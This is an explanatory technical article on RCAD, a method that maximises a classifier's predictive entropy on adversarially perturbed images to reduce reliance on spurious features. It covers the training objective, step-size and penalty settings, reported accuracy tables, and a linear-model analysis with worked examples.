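# Lowering a model's confidence along adversarial directions to unlearn unwanted features

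## What it means to unlearn a feature, and what an adversarial direction is

An image classifier is a model trained on pictures labelled by people to assign one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. It learns whatever in the training pictures helps to predict the label, which can include features nobody meant it to use. A common illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use it in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* to study models that do well on average but badly on the exceptions. A typical error is to label a landbird in front of water as a waterbird. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows an example, with a heat map that links the prediction to the water. *Noise or Signal*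 (2020) also reports that backgrounds alone are enough for fairly successful classification of ordinary object photographs.

Removing that reliance means making the label depend on the bird, so that the same bird gets the same label in front of a lake or a forest. The model does not have to forget any photograph or lose the ability to tell a lake from a forest. Which feature is unwanted depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that for someone sorting the pictures by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction.

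Reliance here means how much a model's predictions change when one feature changes and everything else stays the same. Gu, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Ferrari*, give a closely related quantity, which they call feature sensitivity:

s = E[ ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖ ]

Here f(x) is the model's output on input x, and δ is a random perturbation confined to the part of the input that holds the feature. The ratio compares the change in the output with the size of the perturbation, and E averages over perturbations. Random speckle on the background is a milder test than replacing a lake with a forest, so a model that passes it could still fail when the whole background changes.

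One remedy is to break the link in the data, as Roder and Schweighofer (2026) do in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* by separating the foregrounds of training images from their backgrounds and recombining them. Someone has to know beforehand that the background is the problem, which isn't necessary with Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions (RCAD). Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) proposed RCAD in *Adversarial Unlearning* as an addition to ordinary training. It moves each training input a long way in the direction that most raises the model's error, then trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on the result. They argue that this makes the model unlearn spurious features.

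### Confidence, entropy and the adversarial direction

A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and its confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If it gives the labels duck, gull and sparrow probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its confidence is 0.98. If it gives each label 1/3, its confidence is 1/3, the lowest possible with three labels.

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the whole list is:

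H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

The sum runs over the labels y. With natural logarithms, the list 0.98/0.01/0.01 has an entropy of about 0.11, and the even split has about 1.10, the maximum for three labels. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but two lists with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, 0.50/0.50/0 and 0.50/0.25/0.25 both have a confidence of 0.50, but their entropies are about 0.69 and 1.04. RCAD works on entropy, but its name is still accurate because confidence is at its minimum when entropy is at its maximum.

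Training measures a model's error with a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises only the average loss on the training data. For a neural network, this involves computing a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's weights, and then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.

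The same calculation can be done with the weights fixed and the input varying. The gradient then has one entry for each number in the picture, which gives how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Together the entries form the adversarial direction, the change to the picture that raises the loss fastest for its size.

A model with two inputs illustrates an adversarial direction. Suppose x₁ scores how much the bird looks like a waterbird and x₂ scores how much the background looks like water. The model computes the probability of "waterbird" by applying the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, to x₁ + 3x₂. For a waterbird over water, with both scores at 1, the sum is 4 and the probability is 0.98. The gradient of the loss at that point is about (−0.018, −0.054). The loss therefore rises fastest when both scores fall, with the background score falling three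 times as fast as the bird score because its weight is three times as large. The gradient reflects how much the model uses each input, but it doesn't identify the bird as legitimate or the background as spurious.

The step size, written α, controls how far the input moves:

x̃ = x + α · ∇ₓL(x, y)

Here L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, and x̃ is the perturbed input. Because α multiplies the gradient, the distance moved also depends on how steep the loss is at that input. After a short step, the picture looks the same to a person. Setlur and colleagues take steps about ten times longer than usual for this kind of perturbation, and the result no longer resembles a training picture.

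RCAD shares some elements with two older techniques, adversarial training and label smoothing. Adversarial training also moves inputs along the adversarial direction, but only slightly, and trains the model to keep the original label, since a picture of a duck with imperceptible changes still shows a duck. Label smoothing leaves the inputs alone and softens the target, so that the target output for an ordinary picture of a duck is, say, 0.90/0.05/0.05 instead of 1/0/0. RCAD keeps the ordinary loss on the original pictures and adds a reward for high entropy on pictures moved far along the adversarial direction, on the reasoning that nobody knows what label such a distorted picture should have.

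### Two kinds of spurious feature

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not predict it in general. Two different things fit that description.

Some spurious features are noise that matches the labels by chance in a small sample. With 20 training pictures, two possible labels, and 1,000 features that are no better than coin flips, an average of about 21 features will agree with the label in 15 or more pictures. With 200 pictures, the chance that even one of the thousand agrees in at least three-quarters of them is negligible. Bombari and Mondelli (2023) analyse such a case in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*. They surround each training image with background noise that is independent of the label, train a model, and then show it the noise with the image blanked out. If the output still correlates with the original label,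 the model has memorised the pairing of that noise with that label.

Other spurious features, such as water behind waterbirds, are real regularities of the training data that fail elsewhere. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that used a metal token technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. They also use the moon to illustrate the difference between the two kinds of spurious feature. A small sample may show a correlation between the moon's phase and air pollution, which a new sample corrects. The correlation between tidal range and the brightness of the night persists in new samples because the moon drives both.

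More data from the same source therefore corrects a model's reliance on chance noise but reinforces its reliance on a regularity. An ordinary test set can reveal reliance on chance noise, because that reliance lowers accuracy on new pictures from the same source. Reliance on the water may well raise that accuracy, and it does harm only on the exceptions or on pictures from somewhere else.

The literature uses "spurious" both for features that match the label by chance and for regularities that would persist in more data. Setlur and colleagues explain their method in terms of features that are "pure noise and independent of the true label". Yet for the term they cite *CausalAdv* (2021), which is about a correlation between labels and image style, and for the tendency of large networks to overfit such features they cite Sagawa and colleagues, whose spurious feature is the background. Among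 surveys, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists both selection bias and sampling noise as origins. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* has a category of "sampling-induced" correlations, but it covers biased collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. That is also a regularity, because more pictures collected in the same way would carry the same signature.

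The problem with the landbird over water comes from a regular pattern in the data, while the explanation offered for RCAD concerns chance noise. Even if RCAD works against chance noise, showing that it works against backgrounds requires separate evidence.

### Unlearning a feature and unlearning data

Feature unlearning means reducing a model's reliance on a feature. Much of the research on "machine unlearning" is instead about data unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular examples, called the forget set. Privacy law originally motivated this research, because a person may withdraw consent after a company has trained a model on their records. For a table of personal data, *Benchmarking Federated Machine Unlearning methods for Tabular Data* (2025) describes feature unlearning as dropping a column, such as age, for everyone, and data unlearning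 as dropping one person's row.

Unlearning data and unlearning a feature can each succeed without the other. If we delete a hundred waterbird pictures from a large collection and retrain, the new model will probably rely on the water just as the old one did. A model that ignores backgrounds may still carry traces of every picture in its training set. However, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, construct a case in which deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data leads a retrained model to give up an easy shortcut and learn a different feature.

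The reference point for data unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) note that the retrained model may still label the forget-set examples correctly, because it has learnt enough from similar ones. They propose to call the goal of matching this retrained model "untraining" and to keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, with a model that never trained on any instance of it as the reference.

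Even that wider sense of unlearning is hard to apply to a background, because it requires a well-defined part of the training data to leave out, and every bird picture has a background. Leaving out all the pictures with water would remove most of the waterbirds. Gu and colleagues describe a similar obstacle to cutting the feature out of each picture and keeping the rest. Covering the region with noise or a black block can damage the training images so badly that the retrained model is a poor standard for comparison. This is one reason they measure sensitivity.

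*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires the model's output to be statistically independent of the feature, so that nobody could infer the feature from the output. This may be appropriate for a protected attribute such as a person's sex, but it is too strict for the bird example. Waterbirds appear over water more often, so even a perfect classifier that used only the bird would give outputs correlated with the background. A definition based on reliance avoids this problem because reliance depends on how the output changes when the background changes and the bird does not.

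### Three claims that "unlearned" can stand for

In the weakest sense, a model has unlearned a feature if its confidence is low on the perturbed inputs used in training. The RCAD penalty directly encourages this, and we can check it by calculating the entropy of the model's predictions on those inputs. But a flexible network could satisfy the penalty by detecting heavily distorted images and lowering its confidence only on those, without changing its predictions on natural photographs.

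A stronger claim is that the model relies less on the feature in natural inputs where it misleads. The owner of the bird classifier wanted this for pictures of landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Sagawa and colleagues divide the data into four groups by label and background and record the highest error in any group. That error can also fall because the model has become better at recognising birds in general, so changing the background behind the same bird is a more direct test. People also use context, so *Spawrious* (2023) treats a background feature as harmful when it can trigger the class with no such object in the picture.

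The strongest claim about unlearning a feature is that it can no longer be read from the model or easily restored. A neural network classifier typically computes an internal representation of the picture, which a final layer, the head, turns into label probabilities. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a way to reduce reliance on the background by retraining only the head. The earlier layers don't change, so any background information in the representation remains, and a later change to the head could bring it back into use. In related work on data unlearning, Dolgova and colleagues prove that two models can encode different features yet give the same outputs on a set of inputs, then give different outputs after a single training step on their heads.

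A feature is suppressed if the unwanted behaviour is gone on the inputs trained on, but the feature still drives predictions elsewhere or is easy to restore. It is removed if it no longer drives predictions on any input tested and is not easy to restore. Suppression is enough for a fixed tool that sorts bird pictures, provided its labels stop depending on the water in the picture, but a model that other people will go on training may need removal. Whether a feature can still be read from a model's representations also depends on the predictor used to read it. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that when a method erases a concept from representations, the guarantee may hold only against a chosen class of predictors, such as linear classifiers, and a more flexible predictor might still recover the feature.

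## The training objective, its settings and the accuracy it gained

RCAD replaces the loss function of an ordinary training run and leaves the rest of the run alone. Setlur and colleagues present it as a five-line function. The opening line names the inputs, which are a picture x, its label y and two settings, the step size α and a penalty weight λ. The other four lines calculate:

L = −log p(y | x)

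x̃ = x + α · ∇ₓL

H = −Σ p(y′ | x̃) log p(y′ | x̃)

J = L − λ · H

L is the ordinary loss on the original picture, x̃ is the picture after the step along the adversarial direction, and H is the predictive entropy at x̃. The published formula for the step is x − α∇ₓ log p(y | x), which is equivalent because the loss is the negative log probability. The last line subtracts λ times the entropy from the loss, and training adjusts the weights to minimize J. Because the adversarial direction changes with the weights, the function must recompute x̃ each time the same picture comes up.

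Suppose the model gives a picture of a duck the probabilities 0.98/0.01/0.01 for duck, gull and sparrow, so that L is 0.020. After the step to x̃, it predicts 0.05/0.90/0.05, a confident "gull". This prediction has an entropy of 0.39, so with λ = 0.02 the function returns 0.020 − 0.008 = 0.012. An even split at x̃ would lower the result to about −0.002. Training therefore pushes the model towards an even split at x̃, and would do so even if the prediction there were a confident "duck", whereas adversarial training would push the model towards "duck".

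### Does the weight update account for the movement of x̃?

The weights affect the entropy term through the model's prediction at x̃ and through the location of x̃, since the step to x̃ follows the model's gradient. When computing the weight update, a program can account for both effects or treat x̃ as a fixed image. Accounting for both requires differentiating a gradient, which takes more time and memory.

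Whether the program treats x̃ as fixed can change the direction of the update. For example, the two-input bird model from the previous section applies the logistic function to x₁ + 3x₂, and a waterbird over water scores 1 on both inputs. With α = 20, the step moves the bird score to 0.64 and the background score to −0.08. The step size has to be this large because the model is confident here, so its gradient is small. The weighted sum at x̃ is 0.40, and entropy rises as the sum approaches zero. If the program treats x̃ as fixed, the entropy term lowers the weight on the bird and slightly raises the weight on the background, because the background score has become negative. If the program accounts for the movement of x̃, the entropy term lowers both weights, the bird's by about 1.6 times as much as the background's. Two people could therefore implement the same five lines and train different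 models. But this is a single example in a toy model, and the ordinary loss also acts on both weights, so the example doesn't predict the outcome of a whole training run.

Taken literally, the formula requires the full calculation, since the weights appear in both places. Setlur and colleagues' proof for a linear model also uses it, so the step contributes a term in 2α to the gradient, where a fixed x̃ would contribute one in α. Their five-line function doesn't settle the question because it is a sketch not written for any particular library, and libraries differ. By default, PyTorch treats a computed gradient as a constant, while JAX keeps its dependence on the weights. Anyone reproducing the published numbers would need to check this point in the released code.

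### The step size

Most of the evidence on settings comes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels and 50,000 training pictures. Setlur and colleagues also drew random subsets of 10,000 and 2,000 training pictures from it to test the effect of scarce data. They used α = 0.5 and λ = 0.02 on every dataset except the 2,000-picture subset, where they used α = 1.0 and λ = 0.1.

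Setlur and colleagues varied the step size α from 0.1 to 1.2 on the 2,000-picture subset and found that RCAD improved test accuracy only when α was above about 0.5. They report that with smaller steps, a person can't tell the new picture from the original. That would explain the result, because the entropy term then lowers the model's confidence on a picture that still clearly shows the original object, while the ordinary loss raises it. However, they ran this experiment on only one dataset, and used the value where the benefit began for the other five.

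The α in RCAD multiplies something different from the α in adversarial training, so comparing RCAD's 0.5 with the usual value of about 0.05, as the paper does, doesn't show that RCAD's step is ten times as long. In the paper's formula for adversarial training, α multiplies only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every number in the picture moves up or down by the same amount. A CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each moves by 0.05, the picture moves a total distance of about 2.8. In the RCAD formula, α multiplies the gradient itself. With α = 0.5, the picture moves 2.8 only if the gradient has a length of about 5.5, and ten times as far only if the gradient has a length of about 55.

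The gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in the correct label. In the two-input bird model, α = 0.5 lowers the sum only from 4 to 3.91, so x̃ is almost the same as x. A neural network can have much steeper gradients, and the example pictures in the paper look heavily distorted. Still, if the code follows the formula, the pictures the model already classifies most confidently will change least. For those pictures, the entropy term would act much like the older technique of Pereyra and colleagues, which penalised confidence on the training data itself.

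Because the step uses the gradient itself, the right value of α depends on how pixel values are scaled, and many programs rescale them before training. If a program multiplies every value by 4, the gradient becomes 4 times smaller and the same visible change requires a step 4 times longer, so the equivalent α is 16 times larger. Programs also tend to average the loss over a batch before computing gradients, which divides each picture's gradient by the batch size. With the batches of 128 that Setlur's group used for most datasets, a programmer who overlooked this would take steps 128 times too short and, judging by the step-size experiment, would see no benefit.

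### The penalty weight and the cost

λ sets how much the model gains from being unsure at x̃. With 100 labels, entropy can't exceed about 4.6, so at λ = 0.02 the largest possible reward is 0.09. That equals the loss from giving the correct label a probability of 0.91 instead of 1. At the start of training, when a model that guesses among 100 labels has a loss of 4.6, the entropy term hardly matters. It starts to matter once the model fits most of its training pictures and the average loss has fallen to a similar size. On the smallest dataset, λ = 0.1 raises the largest possible reward to 0.46.

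Setlur and colleagues report that RCAD takes at most 30% more time per batch than standard training with data augmentation, which uses randomly altered copies of the pictures. RCAD roughly doubles the arithmetic, because it sends a second picture through the network and computes a second set of gradients for it. Differentiating through x̃ would add more. Loading and augmenting the pictures may have taken up a good part of the time in their set-up, which would explain why the reported increase is so much smaller. Where computation is the bottleneck, the increase could be well above 30%. They ran each experiment on at most two GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, a consumer model from 2017, and most runs took less than 20 hours.

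### Entropy or label smoothing at the distant picture

RCAD maximizes entropy at x̃. Setlur and colleagues also tried discouraging confidence there with label smoothing on the same perturbed images. This did worse than RCAD on every dataset with a short step of α = 0.02, but with α = 0.5 it did about as well as RCAD, or perhaps better, on a few of them.

The result suggests that the distance matters more than the exact form of the penalty. The paper calls label smoothing a relaxed form of entropy maximisation, and how relaxed it is depends on ε, the share of the target that goes to the other labels. With 100 labels, the target is an even split only when ε is 0.99. At ε = 0.2, the value the paper uses for ordinary label smoothing on most datasets, the original label would still have a target probability of 0.8. A model trained this way would learn to classify a heavily distorted image of a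 duck as probably a duck. If this worked as well as RCAD, it would be evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from making the model unsure.

Even when label smoothing targets an even split, it acts differently from entropy maximisation on a very confident model. The entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as one probability approaches 1, so entropy maximisation has little effect on the predictions it is meant to correct. For a prediction of 0.98/0.01/0.01, the entropy gradient on the leading label's score (the number the network computes just before converting scores to probabilities) has a size of about 0.09, compared with about 0.65 for label smoothing. This could be one reason label smoothing kept up with RCAD at the larger step size.

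### Accuracy on six image datasets

Setlur and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They ran each method ten times and kept the version of the model that did best on held-out validation images. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (ten labels), Tiny ImageNet (200 labels), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), and CIFAR-100 and its two subsets.

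The main experiment adds RCAD to four existing techniques for reducing overfitting. These are data augmentation, label smoothing, MixUp (which blends pairs of pictures and their labels) and a combination of CutOut and CutMix (which blank out part of a picture or paste in part of another). Across six datasets, RCAD improved test accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, with the largest effects on the small datasets. However, the comparisons aren't independent, because half of them use CIFAR-100 or its subsets, which share one set of test pictures.

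A second experiment compares RCAD with other uses of adversarial examples. Adversarial training here uses the fast gradient sign method, the single sign-based step described above. Zhao and colleagues' method, ME-ADA, searches over several steps for a nearby picture on which the model has high loss and high entropy, then adds it to the training data with the original picture's label. The table gives the average test accuracy, in percent, that Setlur and colleagues report.

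| Dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training | ME-ADA | RCAD | RCAD with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 pictures | 28.5 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 pictures | 60.4 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-100, all 50,000 pictures | 76.4 | 73.2 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
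| SVHN | 97.5 | 95.4 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

RCAD beats standard training on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. The gains of 1–3 points in the paper's summary are for RCAD combined with existing techniques. Without label smoothing, only the two CIFAR-100 subsets show a gain of more than one point in this table. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy is already high, the gain is small, but RCAD removes about a tenth of the remaining errors.

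Adversarial training lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by 1.4 to 4 points. Its purpose is to make a model withstand small malicious changes to a picture, and Setlur's group acknowledges that some of the adversarial methods target robustness. RCAD beats ME-ADA, a closer competitor, by 0.1 to 1.5 points and needs about half the computation. The comparison may favour RCAD somewhat, because the adversarial methods kept the settings from their original papers, while RCAD used settings that worked well on these datasets, with separate ones for the smallest.

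The differences between methods are mostly larger than the variation between runs. The 95% confidence intervals for RCAD are at most 0.09 points either way, but they cover only the variation from repeating the training and testing on the same pictures. With CIFAR-100's 10,000 test pictures, a measured accuracy of 77% could differ from the true accuracy by about 0.8 points either way. Comparing two methods on the same pictures is more precise, since both are tested on the same difficult cases, but a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points might still disappear on a new set of test pictures.

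### The amount of data

Setlur's group argues that RCAD works by countering chance matches between features and labels. If so, it should help most when there is little data. The group tested this on CIFAR-100 with training sets of six sizes, again reporting test accuracy in percent.

| Training pictures | Standard training | Label smoothing | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 21.3 |
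| 2,000 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 30.4 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| 10,000 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| 50,000 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 77.7 |

The gain over standard training falls from 2.9 points with 500 pictures to 1.3 with 50,000. This fits the explanation, but it would also fit many others, because any technique that limits overfitting can help more when data are scarce.

RCAD's lead over label smoothing also shrinks, from 1.3 points with 500 pictures to 0.3 with 50,000. Even the 0.3-point lead is uncertain, because RCAD scores 77.7% on the full dataset in this table but 77.3% in the comparison with adversarial methods, which would put it slightly behind label smoothing at 77.4%. Label smoothing needs no second pass through the network, so someone with plenty of data who would use only one of the two methods could save compute by choosing it.

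Combining RCAD with label smoothing gives stronger evidence for RCAD. On the full CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone gains 1.0 point over standard training, RCAD alone gains 0.9 or 1.3, and the combination gains 2.7. On the 2,000-picture subset, adding RCAD to label smoothing raises accuracy from 29.2% to 32.2%. Label smoothing already makes the model less confident on its training pictures, and the group had tuned the amount of smoothing on validation pictures, so RCAD should add little if it only did the same thing. The distant pictures therefore seem to contribute something beyond lower confidence on the training pictures.

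### A larger network and regression

Setlur and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiments with Wide ResNet 28-10, a much larger network than ResNet-18. With 2,000 training pictures, accuracy was 30.2% with standard training and 32.3% with RCAD, a gain similar to ResNet-18's. With more data, the larger network gained much less than ResNet-18 had. Its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9% with 10,000 pictures and from 81.2% to 81.4% with all 50,000, compared with gains of 1.5 and 0.9 points for ResNet-18.

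The paper describes RCAD's advantage over ME-ADA as slightly smaller with the larger network, which is accurate for two of the three datasets. On the full CIFAR-100, the advantage is slightly larger, at 0.4 points, because ME-ADA did worse than standard training. RCAD's advantage over standard training matters more when deciding whether to use RCAD at all, and it fell by about three-quarters on the two larger datasets. Two network sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect large gains from RCAD in big models with ample data.

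RCAD also applies to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label. In Setlur and colleagues' regression experiments, the model outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over possible answers. They measured the negative log-likelihood on test data, which is lower when the model gives more probability to values near the true one.

| Dataset | Standard training | ME-ADA | RCAD |
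|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.85 | 3.01 | 2.60 |
| Concrete | 3.25 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Energy | 1.85 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Wine | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Yacht | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.54 |

RCAD did better than standard training on four datasets and worse on Wine. Its largest improvement was on Boston, where it gave the true values about 28% more probability density (geometric mean). On Wine it gave them about 11% less. The difference between RCAD and ME-ADA on Concrete is within the margin of error.

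These results provide less evidence about features than the image results do. The entropy of a bell curve with variance σ² is ½ log(2πeσ²), which doesn't depend on the mean. A model can therefore satisfy the penalty by predicting a larger variance at x̃, without changing how its mean, the actual prediction, responds to any feature. Better variance estimates alone would improve the log-likelihood, so a higher log-likelihood doesn't show that the mean became more accurate.

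### Applying RCAD to a model that is already trained

The image experiments above used RCAD from the start of training, so they don't test unlearning in the sense of removing something a model has already learned. They show that RCAD can produce a better model, which might mean that the model never came to rely on some noisy features. Removing such reliance from an existing model is a different task, and the relevant one for someone who discovers a problem with a classifier they have already trained.

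Apart from a small synthetic example, Setlur and colleagues report one experiment of this kind. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 labels, and trained it further with either the standard loss or RCAD. The original model's accuracy was 69.81%. Further training raised it to 77.45% with the standard loss and 77.76% with RCAD. Top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five most likely labels, was 93.21% with the standard loss and 93.29% with RCAD.

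Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the additional training, and RCAD accounts for 0.31 points. Over seven runs, the 95% intervals for the main figure don't overlap, but those for the top-five figure do. The authors call the results preliminary because they reused the Tiny ImageNet settings without tuning them and couldn't include ME-ADA, which needed more memory than their graphics cards had. Better settings might produce a larger gain. The experiment shows that RCAD can be added to an existing model without lowering its accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures doesn't show which features, if any, the model stopped using.

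### Experiments that would separate the explanations

All of these figures come from the group that proposed the method. Setlur et al.'s *Maximizing Entropy on Adversarial Examples Can Improve Generalization* describes an earlier version called Maximum Predictive Entropy, with the same gain of 1–3 points when added to existing techniques and the same 30% slowdown. It is an early report of the same work, so it isn't an independent replication.

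RCAD combines a direction, a distance and a penalty on confidence. The step-size experiment varies the distance and the label-smoothing experiment varies the penalty, but Setlur and colleagues report no experiment that varies only the direction. The obvious control would move each picture the same distance in a random direction and maximise entropy there. A random direction in a picture made of 3,072 numbers is almost at right angles to the gradient, so typically only about 1/55 of the step would go along the gradient. If random steps improved accuracy as much as adversarial ones, the benefit would come from making the model unsure about strange pictures in general. The method's name and the explanation of why it unlearns features both depend on random steps doing worse.

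The experiments also include no dataset with a labelled spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds, so they can't show whether RCAD reduces errors on images where that feature is misleading. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because relying on backgrounds can raise it. RCAD could improve accuracy on these six datasets even if the model relied on backgrounds as much as before, or more.

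## Why the penalty shrinks a spurious feature in simple models

A linear classifier's weights show directly which features it has stopped using, whereas accuracy on photographs can't show this for a network. Setlur and colleagues prove that RCAD can drive a linear classifier's weights on noise features almost to zero. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) had set up a very similar problem in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* to study a method that makes a model more confident on unlabelled data.

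### The linear problem

Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The one true feature, x₁, follows a normal distribution with mean βy and variance σ₁², so a larger β puts the two classes further apart. The other d features, x₂, have mean zero whatever the label. They carry no information about y, but in a small sample some will correlate with it by chance.

The model gives a weight w₁ to the true feature and a list of weights w₂ to the noise features. Its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂·x₂, and it predicts the label from the sign of the score. Multiplying the score by the label gives the signed score, m = y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct.

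The weight vector can have length at most one, and the proof rescales it to length one after every update. Without the rescaling, the model could lower its confidence and raise its entropy by shrinking all its weights by the same factor, without changing any prediction. With the length fixed at one, w₁² + ‖w₂‖² = 1, so reducing the noise weights w₂ increases the true weight w₁. The best classifier is w = (1, 0, …, 0).

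The analysis uses the margin loss, max(0, γ − m), in place of the negative log probability. The loss is zero once the signed score m reaches the margin γ. Below γ, the loss rises by one for every unit that m falls.

### How the step and the entropy act on a score

For an example below the margin, the gradient of this loss with respect to the input is −yw. The perturbed input is therefore x̃ = x − αyw, and with weights of length one its signed score is

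y(w·x̃) = m − α‖w‖² = m − α

The step lowers an example's signed score by exactly α if that score is below the margin. Beyond the margin the gradient is zero, so the step doesn't change the example.

The step changes each feature in proportion to its weight. With weights of 0.8 on the true feature and 0.6 on a single noise feature, a step of α = 0.7 moves the true feature by 0.56 and the noise feature by 0.42. The adversarial direction contains more of the true feature than of the noise, and it is the same for every example with the same label. Unlearning in this model therefore can't depend on the step changing mainly the noise feature.

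Setlur and colleagues also replace the entropy with exp(−|t|), where t is the score at x̃. Both functions peak at a score of zero, where the model is undecided, and fall off roughly exponentially on either side. Chen and colleagues, who use the same replacement, describe it as accurate up to a constant factor. This holds only over a limited range of scores, because the ratio of the entropy to exp(−|t|) grows roughly as 1 + |t|, from 0.69 at zero to about 6 at a score of 5. The entropy is also flat at its peak, while exp(−|t|) has a sharp point and so pushes scores toward zero most strongly when they are already close to it.

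With these changes, the entropy part of RCAD becomes

maximise the average of exp(−|m − α|)

over the examples below the margin. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when m = α. In the linear model, then, maximising entropy at x̃ amounts to asking for a signed score of α on the original input. Since α is positive, that is a correct prediction with moderate confidence. The label enters through the direction of the step, which distinguishes RCAD from a penalty that only lowers confidence.

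### A worked example with two points

Suppose w = (0.8, 0.6), the margin is 2, and two examples with y = +1 are at x = (1, 0.5) and x = (1, −0.5). The true feature is 1 in both, and only the noise differs. The signed scores are 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Both are below the margin, so both points move.

The score at x̃ is w·x − α‖w‖², and its gradient with respect to the weights is x − 2αw if the calculation accounts for the movement of x̃. The gradient of exp(−|t|) is therefore −sign(t) · exp(−|t|) · (x − 2αw). For α = 0.7, the first point has a score of 0.4 after the step and contributes

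−0.670 × (−0.12, −0.34) = (0.080, 0.228)

The second point has a score of −0.2 and contributes

0.819 × (−0.12, −1.34) = (−0.098, −1.097)

Their average is about (−0.009, −0.435). The table shows one update with a learning rate of 0.1, for this step size and for a much smaller one.

| | α = 0.7 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores after the step | 0.4 and −0.2 | 1.09 and 0.49 |
| Average gradient | (−0.009, −0.435) | (−0.467, 0.075) |
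| Weights after the update | (0.799, 0.557) | (0.753, 0.607) |
| Weights rescaled to length one | (0.82, 0.57) | (0.78, 0.63) |

The large step reduces the noise weight from 0.60 to 0.57, and the small step increases it to 0.63. With α = 0.7, the true weight grows only because of the rescaling. In the main text, Setlur's group describes the update as a projection that only shortens weight vectors longer than one, so the projection would not change this vector.

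The result barely changes if the program treats x̃ as fixed. For α = 0.7, the average gradient is then (0.033, −0.403), and the rescaled weights are the same to two decimal places.

Using the actual entropy instead of exp(−|t|) changes the speed of the weight updates more than their direction. At α = 0.7, the gradient on the noise weight is −0.017, about 1/26 as large as with exp(−|t|). At α = 0.01, the actual entropy lowers both weights, but it lowers the true weight by a larger proportion, so the noise weight still rises to 0.61 after rescaling.

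### Why a short step strengthens the noise

After the large step, the two scores are on opposite sides of zero. Shifting both in the same direction would bring one closer to zero and push the other away. To bring both close to zero, the model has to reduce the difference between them, which comes entirely from the noise. With the same weights but no noise in the examples, both scores would be 0.1, and the average of exp(−|t|) would be 0.90 instead of 0.74.

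After the small step, both scores are still clearly positive, so lowering both raises the entropy. Reducing the true feature's weight is the most effective way to do this because that feature is 1 in both examples. Setlur and colleagues similarly explain that small steps fail because the perturbed input still contains much of the true feature, which the entropy term makes the model unlearn.

The curve exp(−|t|) is also convex on either side of its peak, so spreading scores apart there raises their average entropy. Removing the noise from the examples at α = 0.01 would lower the average from 0.474 to 0.454, so maximising entropy favours keeping the noise.

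This also explains why RCAD maximises entropy even though Chen and colleagues, whose work it borrows from, remove spurious features by minimising it. Their model's scores on unlabelled data are mostly far from zero, where the entropy curve is convex. Noise raises the average entropy there, so minimising entropy removes the noise. RCAD first moves the scores to the peak of the curve, where noise lowers the average entropy and maximising it removes the noise. If the step were too small, RCAD would maximise entropy where Chen and colleagues show that it should be minimised.

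### The theorem

Setlur and colleagues formalise and prove this idea in Theorem 5.3. Suppose there is enough data, standard training has already partly learnt the true feature, and the step is large relative to the noise. Then maximising the entropy term from that starting point makes the noise weights as small as desired, with high probability.

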